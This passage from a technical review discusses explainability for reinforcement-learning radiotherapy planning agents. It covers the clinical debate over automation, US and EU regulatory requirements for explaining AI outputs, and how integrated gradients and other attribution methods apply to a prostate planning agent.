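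In *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026) make a stronger demand, arguing that a clinician who cannot see how a system reached its recommendation can only approve it without scrutiny or reject it. For example, a system might recommend chemotherapy without indicating whether the reason was the tumour's grade, its stage or a genomic pattern. The argument is persuasive for chemotherapy because the bare recommendation gives the oncologist nothing to inspect. It is weaker for radiotherapy planning, because the plan includes a dose for every voxel and the physician can check it against the clinical criteria without knowing how the system produced it.

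That check can miss a needlessly poor plan like those Moore and colleagues found in the prostate trial. A list of the inputs that influenced the agent would not reveal the problem either. A prediction of the dose achievable for this patient's anatomy would be more useful.

Patients also have questions about AI in their care. Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. Of those who described a concern, roughly a third wanted a human professional to stay in control of their care, and about as many questioned whether AI would be accurate and unbiased. Among all respondents, 84% said that assurance of professionals' continued involvement would make AI more acceptable in their care, and 61% said the same of a clear explanation of how AI works. Comfort with AI-assisted diagnosis rose from 32% among people who reported no understanding of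 AI to 93% among those who reported a good understanding. This difference doesn't establish that explanations produce comfort, since people who already like the technology may read more about it.

Regulators are concerned only with the whole system, because they need to know whether a device performs as claimed across many patients. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of one adjustment for one patient would give them very little evidence of that.

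### Should designers minimise human intervention?

How much explanation a planner needs depends on how much planning is still done by hand, and medical physicists disagree about how much that should be. In a formal debate (Cardenas and colleagues), Carlos Cardenas of the University of Alabama at Birmingham argues that automated planning systems should minimise human intervention, and Joseph Harms of Washington University in St. Louis argues against this.

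Cardenas starts from the uneven quality of human planning. He cites an inter-institutional study that found wide variation between planners, which neither their planning systems nor their demographics explained. Automation can reduce this variation. In one prostate study, seven planners planned 15 patients with and without knowledge-based planning, which roughly halved the interquartile range of overall plan quality. In a study of 30 consecutive head-and-neck patients, clinicians chose between a manual and an automatic plan without knowing which was which, and they chose the automatic plan for 29 patients. Automation also cut the operator's active time by about half, from 64 minutes.

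He also argues that more patients can start treatment sooner if skilled staff spend less time on routine plans. In a meta-analysis he cites, head-and-neck cancer patients had a 9% higher risk of death for every four weeks of delay to their radical radiotherapy. A US survey found vacancy rates of 11.4% in medical dosimetry and 10.7% in radiation therapy.

Cardenas wants to minimise the repeated trial and error of setting objectives and weights for each patient. Clinicians would set out their intentions in templates and scorecards beforehand, handle the exceptions and still approve every plan.

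Harms agrees that manual planning varies and that automation can make it more consistent, but he denies that designers must therefore minimise human intervention. He argues that planners who regularly work with an algorithm learn where it fails and look at its plans more closely than people who only review them. He also wants automation to raise the minimum quality of plans without limiting how good they can become. At his previous institution, plans from RapidPlan, a commercial knowledge-based product, were about as good as manual plans, and better than them when planners also intervened during the optimisation.

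Harms and Cardenas draw opposite conclusions from the same breast cancer study. Of 50 AI-generated plans, 37 met every clinical goal unchanged, and small manual adjustments raised the number to 43. Harms takes this as evidence that planners add value, while Cardenas emphasizes that most patients needed no edits. Dosimetrists also adjusted 35% of the plans that had already met every goal. Harms attributes this to a qualitative judgement that dose figures don't capture, whereas Cardenas considers routine "tweaking" a source of variability and rework. A blinded comparison of those plans before and after adjustment could show who is right, but neither debater cites one.

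Harms and Cardenas both discuss a survey in which 62% of dosimetrists said that automated plans were less useful because they were hard to modify. Harms takes this as a reason to involve planners in the system's design and daily use. Cardenas replies that a frequent need to intervene is a design failure. He recommends better first plans and an efficient way to edit the few that an automated check flags.

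The 62% figure deserves less weight than either gives it. Petragallo, Bardach and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation*, contacted 171 dosimetrists in California between August 2020 and April 2021, and 34 completed the survey. The 62% is 21 people, whom the paper's results section describes as more likely to use automated planning if its plans were easier to modify, a slightly milder complaint. A random sample of 34 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. It leaned towards younger dosimetrists and people active on LinkedIn. Only 41% of respondents used automated planning at least weekly, and the survey's product categories did not include reinforcement learning.

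The survey also suggests that better explanations would not remove every objection to automation. Of the 34 respondents, 20 disliked automated planning because they enjoyed optimising plans and did not want to lose that work, and 21 worried about the job market for dosimetrists. Yet 25 said they would want to use automated planning if it worked well.

Difficulty modifying a plan is a different problem from difficulty understanding it, and a dosimetrist who cannot change a plan gains little from learning why the algorithm produced it. The prostate agent would partly avoid the modification problem, because its final result includes ordinary TPPs that a planner could in principle open and change. After 16 automatic adjustments, however, the planner may not know which of the nine settings to change first. An explanation of the agent's earlier decisions might help, but nobody has tested this with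 planners.

Harms also claims that automated planning systems are explainable only if people interact with them regularly. Interaction helps users predict a system's behaviour, but an experienced user can predict that a tool will leave hot spots in the rectum without knowing why it does so. The prostate agent would also be harder than usual to predict, because its choices are partly random.

Cardenas has the better evidence on routine plans, since clinicians in blinded studies often preferred automatic plans or judged them usable as they were. But much of this evidence comes from template-based and rule-driven systems, and he offers only an expectation that newer methods will do at least as well. Harms is more convincing on supervision. Someone has to recognise a plan that should be rejected, and a clinic where hardly anyone plans by hand will eventually have fewer people who can do this.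 Both debaters cite *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?* (Callens, Malone and colleagues, 2024), a review that Cardenas co-wrote. It says that human oversight and expertise must complement automation, and it calls for research on human factors.

### Could the physician talk to the system?

Jafar and Jia propose a way to keep a person involved without any manual tuning. Their system, which would take comments directly from the physician instead of through a planner, has three modules:

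- An evaluation module assesses the plan against clinical guidelines and what it has learned of the physician's preferences from previously approved plans.
- An execution module, possibly a reinforcement-learning agent, operates the TPS.
- A conversation module, built on a large language model and speech recognition, receives the physician's comments and asks for clarification when necessary.

A physician who found the rectal dose too high could tell the system, which would plan again. This exchange would be about the finished plan, so it would suit the physician's question better than a chart of influential inputs for each of 16 steps. Jafar and Jia expect planning time to fall from days to minutes. They also point out that existing AI planning tools cannot easily incorporate a physician's feedback.

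Jafar and Jia's paper is a perspective article and reports no experiment. A language model could also give a fluent reason for a plan that is unrelated to how the execution module produced it. Jafar and Jia acknowledge that language models sometimes produce false output, and recommend safeguards such as adversarial testing and continuous monitoring after deployment. To assess explainability, they suggest comparing the system's planning strategies with those of human experts. This comparison could expose a strange strategy, but it might miss an agent that follows a familiar-looking sequence for reasons no expert would accept.

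The proposal also shifts work to physicians. Jafar and Jia suggest that trained delegates could do the preliminary evaluation when physicians are too busy, but this would bring back an intermediary. They expect planners to concentrate on complex cases and on reviewing plans made by AI. Harms's question about supervision applies here too, because these planners would have to gain and keep their expertise with much less routine planning to practise on.

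### US rules for planning software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates treatment planning software as a medical device. Its device life-cycle database, *TPLC*, lists planning systems in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The underlying regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Medical charged-particle radiation therapy system*, covers radiation therapy machines and includes "treatment planning computer programs".

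Manufacturers of such software normally submit a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Varian did this for Eclipse 18.1, according to an FDA letter (2024). FDA's *Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA)* (2023) places an automated planning tool under the same regulation. The tool is indicated for cancers including those of the head and neck, cervix and breast. In a blinded review that Cardenas cites, physicians judged 88% of the tool's head-and-neck plans usable without changes, compared with 78% of the plans patients had received.

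Using AI does not seem to move a planning agent into another regulatory category. The FDA has a separate product code for AI that processes images for radiotherapy, but that code excludes plan optimisation. A company selling the prostate agent would therefore probably follow the same route as Eclipse. The classification is binding, but the regulation does not require a manufacturer to explain individual plans. The manufacturer has to show that the product as a whole is as safe and effective as an existing one.

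Two other FDA documents deal with AI more directly. In June 2024 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. They define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, or how it reaches a result. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles even if its model provides no account of its logic. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data and performance, and their plans for monitoring it. It also recommends giving users clear information and suggests doing so with a model card, a short standard summary of what the system does and how well it works. Both documents are nonbinding and mainly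 concern the system as a whole.

US law comes closest to requiring reasons for individual recommendations in its rules on clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals make decisions. A 2016 statute excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exclusion. In the version that the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, replacing one from earlier that month, software must meet four criteria:

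1. It does not process or analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion does call for a form of explanation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated. Katten, another law firm, also lists relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is and whether the decision is urgent, according to an analysis in the National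 Law Review. None of these sources mentions numerical attribution to individual inputs.

Planning software fails the first criterion because it works from medical images. In one of the FDA's examples, software that proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment remains a regulated device if it also analyses brain scans. The prostate agent depends on images too, because the TPS computes the agent's 300 dose-volume inputs from the patient's scan and the agent has no use apart from the TPS. This weakens the argument that the agent meets the criterion because it receives only results from another device, which the FDA generally counts as medical information. The agent also fits the third criterion poorly, because it changes settings up to 20 times without recommending any of the changes to a professional.

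The statute is binding, though the guidance is not. A reviewable basis is a condition for software to stay outside device regulation, but a planning system is almost certainly subject to that regulation.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess. One of these laws, the Medical Devices Regulation, puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. A commercial planning agent would therefore be high-risk under the Act as it stands.

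Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for deployers, in this case hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. If the system has a technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, the instructions must describe that too, but the article does not prescribe a particular method of explanation.

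Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools as a factor in judging whether a person can interpret the output, but again does not prescribe a method. The Act separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, which is close to what Harms asks for.

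Article 86 comes much closer to a right to an individual explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Radiotherapy planning is not on the list, so the patient has no right under Article 86 if a planning agent is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

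Articles 13 and 14 do not bind providers yet. The EU postponed the high-risk requirements through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's list of product laws. If this became law, Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to planning systems directly, but only through medical-device rules.

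The Medical Devices Regulation applies in the meantime. It requires clinical evaluation, risk management and instructions for use, all for the device as a whole, but does not give anyone a right to an explanation of an individual output.

### International principles and professional guidance

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025, building on a list that the US, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. Under the original list, developers should consider how well people can interpret a model's output and focus on how well the human and the AI perform together. They should also give users clear information on the model's intended use, performance, training data and known limitations, and on the basis for its decisions "when available". The principles are voluntary, and they again call for information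 about individual decisions only where the technology can provide it.

The professional guidance closest to radiotherapy comes from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (Hurkmans and colleagues, 2024) contains 19 statements, each either "recommended" or "highly recommended", developed through a Delphi process, in which experts work towards agreement over structured rounds. Its 11 main topics include treatment planning, model testing, quality assurance after updates and ethics, but explanation is not a topic of its own. Harms cites the guideline in arguing that people need interpretable systems to understand when systems fail, and explainable ones to set reasonable expectations. Both purposes concern the system more than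 any single tuning step.

ESTRO (2025) described the guideline as a "roadmap" for developing, validating and reporting AI models. The guideline is not legally binding, but a hospital may adopt its recommendations as local policy.

*AID-RT* offers a more practical form of transparency, a model card for AI in radiotherapy. It came out of a 2023 ESTRO physics workshop and covers the model, its data, its evaluation and its ethical use. For the prostate agent, a completed card could show that all the training plans came from one patient, that the score leaves out the femoral heads, and that the researchers tested the agent only on their own TPS. A physicist deciding whether to trust the agent with a new group of patients would learn more from these facts than from the attributions for any single adjustment.

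### Do regulators require input-level attribution?

None of these texts requires a planning system to report how much each dose-volume input contributed to a decision, though some come closer to requiring this than others.

| Text | Binding? | Explanation of an individual output |
|---|---|---|
| US device classification | Yes | None required |
| US transparency principles and draft AI guidance | No | Logic of the device, when available |
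| US decision-support exclusion | Statute yes, guidance no | Reviewable basis for each recommendation, but planning software almost certainly does not qualify |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, from August 2028 for medical devices | Users must be able to interpret the output, by no set method |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Main elements of a decision, but only for Annex III uses |
| International machine learning principles | No | Basis for decisions, when available |
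| ESTRO-AAPM guideline | No | Not among its main topics |

The physician receives the system's output as a finished plan with dose maps, dose-volume curves and a list of criteria met or missed. Clinicians have interpreted plans in this form for years, including plans from optimisers whose internal calculations they never see. This weakens the best argument that the law requires attribution. That argument, based on Articles 13 and 14, is that a hospital must be able to interpret the system's output, and that nobody can interpret a neural network's output without knowing which inputs produced it.

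The argument would be stronger for a system that presented each adjustment to a planner for approval. The output would then be a proposed change, such as a lower dose threshold for the rectum, and the planner would need some basis for accepting or refusing it. Attribution or a forecast of how the change would affect the dose-volume curves could provide part of that basis. Under the law, the manufacturer can choose what to provide but would have to show that planners can use it.

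Reviewers can ask for more than the published texts require. An FDA reviewer or a notified body that doubted the test results might ask what an agent responds to, and attribution could reasonably be part of the answer. The attribution would have to be accurate, because a misleading explanation in the instructions for use could cause the misinterpretation that Article 13 is meant to prevent.

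## How is a tuning decision attributed to points on the dose-volume curves?

At each planning step, the prostate agent's network turns 300 dose-volume values and its memory into 18 probabilities. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.88 to lowering the rectum's dose threshold. An attribution method gives each point on the three curves a number for how much that point raised or lowered this probability. Abrar and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

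"Raised or lowered" implies a comparison, just as blaming a delay on traffic compares the journey with one on an empty road. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of a signal. For image networks they use a black image, but dose-volume curves have no equally obvious baseline.

### Why the slope at one point is not enough

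The gradient, or slope, is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Multiplying each input by its slope gives a sensible attribution in a linear model, but it can give absurd results in a neural network, where the slope changes with the input values.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so attribution by slope gives x no credit, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. A planning agent could easily have the same problem. If the rectum dose is so far over its limit that the policy is almost certain to protect the rectum, a little more dose barely changes the policy's output, and attribution by slope would give the rectum dose almost no credit.

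Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope over a straight path from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂Fⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the list of actual inputs and x′ is the baseline, with xᵢ and x′ᵢ their values for input i. Fⱼ is the output to explain, the probability of action j. α is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The fraction is the slope of Fⱼ with respect to input i at that position, and the integral averages it over the path. The method multiplies this average by the difference between input i's actual value and its baseline value.

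In the flat-function example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

### An invented policy with two inputs

The following policy is invented, and far simpler than the prostate agent's. It has two inputs, the rectum's V75.5% (r) and the bladder's V88.1% (b), and it protects the rectum more with probability

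p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 5r + 2.5b − 2

This is the logistic function, which turns any number z into a probability. The current plan has r = 0.60, which exceeds the 55% limit, and b = 0.40, which is at the bladder's limit. These values give z = 2 and p = 0.881. With both inputs at zero, z = −2 and p = 0.119. Using zero as the baseline, the method therefore divides a rise of 0.762 between the rectum and the bladder.

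The slope with respect to r is 5p(1 − p). It is 0.525 at the baseline, rises to 1.25 halfway along the path, where p is 0.5, and falls back to 0.525 at the actual input. Multiplying its average, 0.952, by the distance of 0.60 gives the rectum an attribution of 0.571. The slope with respect to b is always half as large, and the distance for b is 0.40, so the bladder's attribution is 0.190. Apart from rounding, the two attributions add up to the total rise in p.

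For a real network nobody solves the integral exactly. A program computes the slopes at m evenly spaced points on the path and averages them:

IGᵢⱼ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂Fⱼ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With four points, the invented policy's attributions are 0.561 and 0.187, and their sum is less than 2% below the true rise. With a single point, which uses only the slope at the actual input, they sum to only 0.420. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is too far off. They used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system built on LSTM cells, which the prostate agent also uses for memory, because the translation network was highly nonlinear.

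### What the method guarantees

The check on the sum relies on a property called completeness. The attributions for an action always add up to its probability at the actual input minus its probability at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢⱼ = Fⱼ(x) − Fⱼ(x′)

It implies sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one value and give different outputs, that value gets a nonzero attribution. The plain slope fails this test in the flat-function example. A companion requirement is that an input with no effect on the function gets zero attribution. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this the dummy axiom.

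Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Some older methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack this property. Their attributions can change when a network's layers are reorganised, even if its outputs stay the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that other methods besides integrated gradients satisfy both sensitivity and implementation invariance, so Abrar and colleagues overstate the case when they write that it "uniquely satisfies" them. The uniqueness result of Sundararajan and colleagues covers only methods that follow a single path from baseline to input. Among these, only the straight path, which integrated gradients uses, always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and interchangeable roles. Methods that average over several paths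 can meet the same requirements and still give different attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input determines the output all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley-Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half the credit. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", so even a correct calculation depends partly on a convention for sharing credit.

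### Different baselines answer different questions

The attributions sum to the difference between the policy's outputs for the plan and for the baseline, even when the baseline is badly chosen, so this property, called completeness, cannot be used to choose a baseline. Each row below uses the same plan for the invented policy and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline (rectum, bladder) | Probability at baseline | Rise to 0.881 | Credit to rectum | Credit to bladder |
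|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.571 | 0.190 |
| 0.55 and 0.40, the clinical limits | 0.852 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.286 | 0.095 |
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0 |

Attributions measured from the zero baseline explain why the policy favours protecting the rectum more than it would if neither organ had any volume above these doses. Attributions measured from the limits show that exceeding the rectum limit adds almost nothing to this preference. The policy would protect the rectum with a probability of 0.852 even if the plan just met both limits. A physicist who saw only the credit of 0.571 might conclude, wrongly for this policy, that the agent had detected the violation and reacted to it.

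The bladder gets no credit in the second row because its value equals its baseline, which makes the first factor in the formula zero. The bladder still affects the policy, since the probability would be 0.731 instead of 0.881 if its V88.1% were zero. With an all-zero baseline, any point on a curve whose actual value is zero also gets no credit. For example, if no part of the rectum receives more than the prescription dose, the points above that dose get no credit, even if the network has learned that zeros there are favorable.

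Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, found the same dependence in a network that estimates global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. The network estimated 15.4°C for a simulated 2022. With a zero baseline, the attributions showed which regions accounted for the difference between 15.4°C and 0°C, and most of the credit went to a broad band between 55° south and 55° north. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they showed which regions accounted for the difference from 14.1°C, and regions such as the Himalayas became important. Integrated gradients and a method based on Shapley values gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method. The researchers think the methods probably agreed because the network was simple and the task nearly linear.

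For classifiers, however, Mamalakis and colleagues argue that one baseline should suffice, provided it favours none of the classes. A policy resembles a classifier with one class per action, so this advice would suit a developer who wants to know what the agent responds to in general. A physicist who wants to know whether a broken limit affected the agent's decision would instead need a baseline at the limits. Someone would have to construct that baseline, because the plan score has only four criteria for each organ at risk and the network needs 100 values. The curves of a similar plan that just passes would be a reasonable substitute.

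Requiring a neutral baseline doesn't narrow the choice to one either. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral baseline lies on the decision boundary, where the network's output doesn't favor any class. If the invented policy has only one alternative action, the baselines in the last two rows of the table both meet this condition, yet the bladder gets a quarter of the credit in one row and none in the other. To choose among neutral baselines, Morasso and colleagues add a rule that picks one boundary point for each input. They tested their procedure only on synthetic data, and an agent with 18 actions has many decision boundaries.

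### Eighteen actions and a memory

Abrar and colleagues treat the 300 dose-volume values and the 64 values of the agent's memory (the cell state c and the hidden state h) as inputs, and they set all 364 to zero in the baseline. They calculate a separate attribution map for each of the 18 actions, so each planning step produces 6,552 attributions.

Completeness makes this manageable, because the attributions from each source can be added up:

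probability of action = probability at baseline + total from DVH + total from c + total from h

In an invented example, the baseline gives each of 18 actions the same probability, 1/18 or about 0.056. The dose-volume curves add 0.35 to the probability of lowering the rectum's threshold, the cell state adds 0.12 and the hidden state subtracts 0.03, which brings the probability to 0.496. The 0.35 from the curves can then be divided by organ or by individual point.

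The 18 maps are not independent. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so an input that makes one action more likely must make others less likely, and its attributions across all 18 actions add up to zero. A rectum point can therefore get a negative attribution for raising the target's weight simply because it makes lowering the rectum's threshold much more likely.

Attributions for the chosen action also do not explain why the agent preferred it to the alternatives, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Integrated gradients can partly address this, because the difference between two actions' maps gives the attributions for the difference between their probabilities. Subtracting the map for "lower the rectum's weight" from the map for "lower the rectum's threshold" would show which dose-volume points favoured lowering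 the threshold over lowering the weight.

To find patterns over many steps, Abrar and colleagues group the maps by leading action. For the curves, this is the action with the highest total attribution from the DVH. The cell state and the hidden state each have their own leading action, which may differ. Because the agent samples its adjustments, it may carry out an action other than the leading one for the curves.

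The memory values are harder to interpret than the curves because an entry in the cell state has no clinical meaning of its own, whereas a point on the rectum curve has a dose and a volume. An attribution of 0.12 to the cell state shows that earlier steps affected the decision, but not which earlier curve did. A developer could in principle find out by treating every curve since the start of planning as an input, which would mean 4,800 dose-volume values by step 16.

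The all-zero baseline is convenient, but it represents a target that receives no dose, which no real plan would have. Halfway along the path, every value on the target curve is half its real size, so only about half of the target receives the prescription dose. The TPS never returns such a plan, because it enforces target coverage. The method therefore averages slopes partly over inputs that the network never received in training. Sundararajan and colleagues also used a baseline that was not a valid input for their text networks, and they report that it worked well. Tests are needed to find out whether the all-zero baseline distorts the results for the prostate agent.

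### What other methods would show

Several other methods can explain an agent's choice of action. For the invented policy they give these results:

| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Current plan with a zero baseline, changing both inputs together | Rectum 0.571, bladder 0.190 |
| Shapley values | Current plan with a zero baseline, changing one input at a time in every order | Rectum 0.612, bladder 0.150 |
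| Perturbation | Current plan with one figure lowered by 5 percentage points | Probability falls by 0.029 for the rectum, 0.014 for the bladder |
| Counterfactual | Current plan with the nearest one that brings the probability down to 0.5 | Rectum V75.5% would have to fall to 20%, and no change to the bladder alone would be enough |

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties have a majority and none has one alone, so each gets a third of the credit. When Shapley values are used to explain an agent, the players are its inputs. An input's Shapley value is how much the result changes when that input is added to those already known, averaged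 over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

Their framework also separates an agent's behaviour from its outcomes. In one of their examples, a road sign determines whether a vehicle turns left or right, but both routes are equally long, so the sign doesn't affect the distance travelled. Similarly, a feature of the bladder curve might determine which of two adjustments a planning agent makes first without affecting the final plan score. Integrated gradients on the policy would give that feature credit, while Shapley values for the expected total reward would give it none. According to *BXRL* (2026), a measure of some behaviour can also replace the total reward. For a planning agent, this might be how often it reverses its own adjustments. This would suit a physicist who wants to understand the system as a whole rather than one tuning step.

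It is hard to decide what it means for a dose-volume point to be "unknown". Beechey and colleagues mostly average the policy over the situations the agent encounters in which the known inputs have the same values. With this averaging, a point the network ignores could get credit for information it shares with its neighbour, because each point on a dose-volume curve nearly determines the next. Filling in the unknown points independently of the known ones prevents this but creates impossible curves.

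Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute here, because the calculation covers every subset of inputs and 300 dose-volume values have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train additional networks to estimate the values instead. For the prostate agent, it might be simpler to treat each of the three curves and two memory vectors as a single input, which gives only 32 subsets, but the result would not show which part of a curve mattered.

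Perturbation methods change part of the input and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied this to agents that play video games and mapped separately how the changes affected the policy and the agent's estimate of its future reward. These methods are attractive for a planner because the change can be small and realistic, such as a drop of 5 percentage points in the share of the rectum that receives more than a given dose. However, lowering a single point on a DVH can make the curve rise again just after it, which no real DVH does, so the change has to cover a stretch of the curve.

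Perturbing an input can also change an action's probability merely by affecting the other actions. The method in *Explain Your Move* (2019) therefore gives a high score only to inputs that strongly affect the chosen action and leave the relative probabilities of the others mostly unchanged. This could be useful for the prostate agent, which chooses among 18 actions. Chen and colleagues found that perturbation methods were better than the alternatives for reconstructing which action an agent would take in Atari games. Those agents received images, so the result may not hold for an agent that receives 300 points on three smooth curves.

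A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) treats finding one as an optimisation problem, where the goal is the smallest change to the agent's situation that makes another action its first choice. For the invented policy, the rectum figure would have to fall to 20%, far below its limit of 55%, before the policy stopped favouring more protection. This shows more clearly than the attributions from a zero baseline that the limit does not affect the policy's choice.

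Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a counterfactual with unrealistic changes wastes the user's time and erodes trust. For example, a rectum V75.5% of 20% may be unachievable for a patient whose rectum lies close against the target. They also argue that definitions from ordinary classifiers do not carry over directly, because an agent's choices depend on its goals and plans as well as its current input. Similarly, because the prostate agent has memory, its preferred action could change while the curves stay the same. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied them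 only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Integrated gradients is a sensible choice for a developer studying what a trained agent responds to. It takes little enough compute to run for every action at every step, and it attributes each action to particular parts of a curve. A planner deciding whether to overrule one adjustment would probably learn more from a realistic perturbation or counterfactual, ideally one that uses curves the TPS has produced.

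## What has attribution shown about a trained planning agent?

Attribution suggests that the prostate agent gradually learned to respond to the parts of the dose-volume curves that break a limit, and to favour adjustments that reduce the excess. This evidence comes from the one full study so far, in which Abrar and colleagues compared versions of the agent from different stages of training (*Physics in Medicine and Biology*, December 2025). Versions whose attributions more closely matched the effects of the adjustments tended to need fewer steps to finish a plan. The results also help to explain why the agent makes an adjustment that looks unsafe in isolation, giving the rectum less priority.

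### Six versions of one agent

Abrar and colleagues chose six checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They named most of them after their training step, so Agent_10 comes from step 100,000 and Agent_20 from step 200,000. Agent_C, from step 120,500, is the version they had tested in their first paper. All six have the same design, reward and training patient, and differ only in how long the network had trained.

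Each checkpoint produced 195 plans, from five runs for each of 39 patients, all from the standard starting settings. The mean initial score is 5.15 in the paper's text but 5.75 in its table.

Abrar and colleagues first illustrate the change with one plan that gives the rectum too much dose. In the untrained network, the points on the rectum curve contribute almost nothing to the probability of the leading action. In a trained checkpoint, the same points have clearly positive attributions. They interpret this as the agent learning to detect violations and using them to promote an adjustment.

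They also show that a representative agent, given the all-zero baseline as input at a representative planning step, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all 18 actions. Its preference for one action therefore came from the curves and the memory, although the baseline became less neutral as training went on.

### Do the attributions match the improvements?

One plan could be a lucky example, so Abrar and colleagues devised a measure that covers every planning step. It compares the organs that promoted an adjustment with the organs that the adjustment helped. For each possible adjustment, the calculation has three parts:

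1. Add up the attributions of the 100 points on each curve. This gives a list A of three numbers, for the target, the bladder and the rectum.
2. Measure how much the adjustment improves each of the three structures. This gives a second list, R.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is A · R / (|A| |R|).

The cosine is 1 if the two lists are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Suppose the target, bladder and rectum curves add 0.05, 0.02 and 0.30 to the probability of lowering the rectum's dose threshold. Suppose also that lowering it reduces the rectum's excess by 10 percentage points, increases the target's by 4 and leaves the bladder's unchanged. The cosine is 0.85, because the rectum's curve added the most to the probability and the rectum's excess fell the most. If the adjustment had only reduced the bladder's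 excess, the cosine would be 0.07.

The similarity for a checkpoint is an average over planning steps:

Similarity = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ cos(Aᵢⱼ, Rᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of adjustment j at step i, and N is the number of steps. Adjustments the agent would almost never make therefore contribute little. Calculating the formula requires knowing the effect of all 18 adjustments at each step, including those the agent did not choose.

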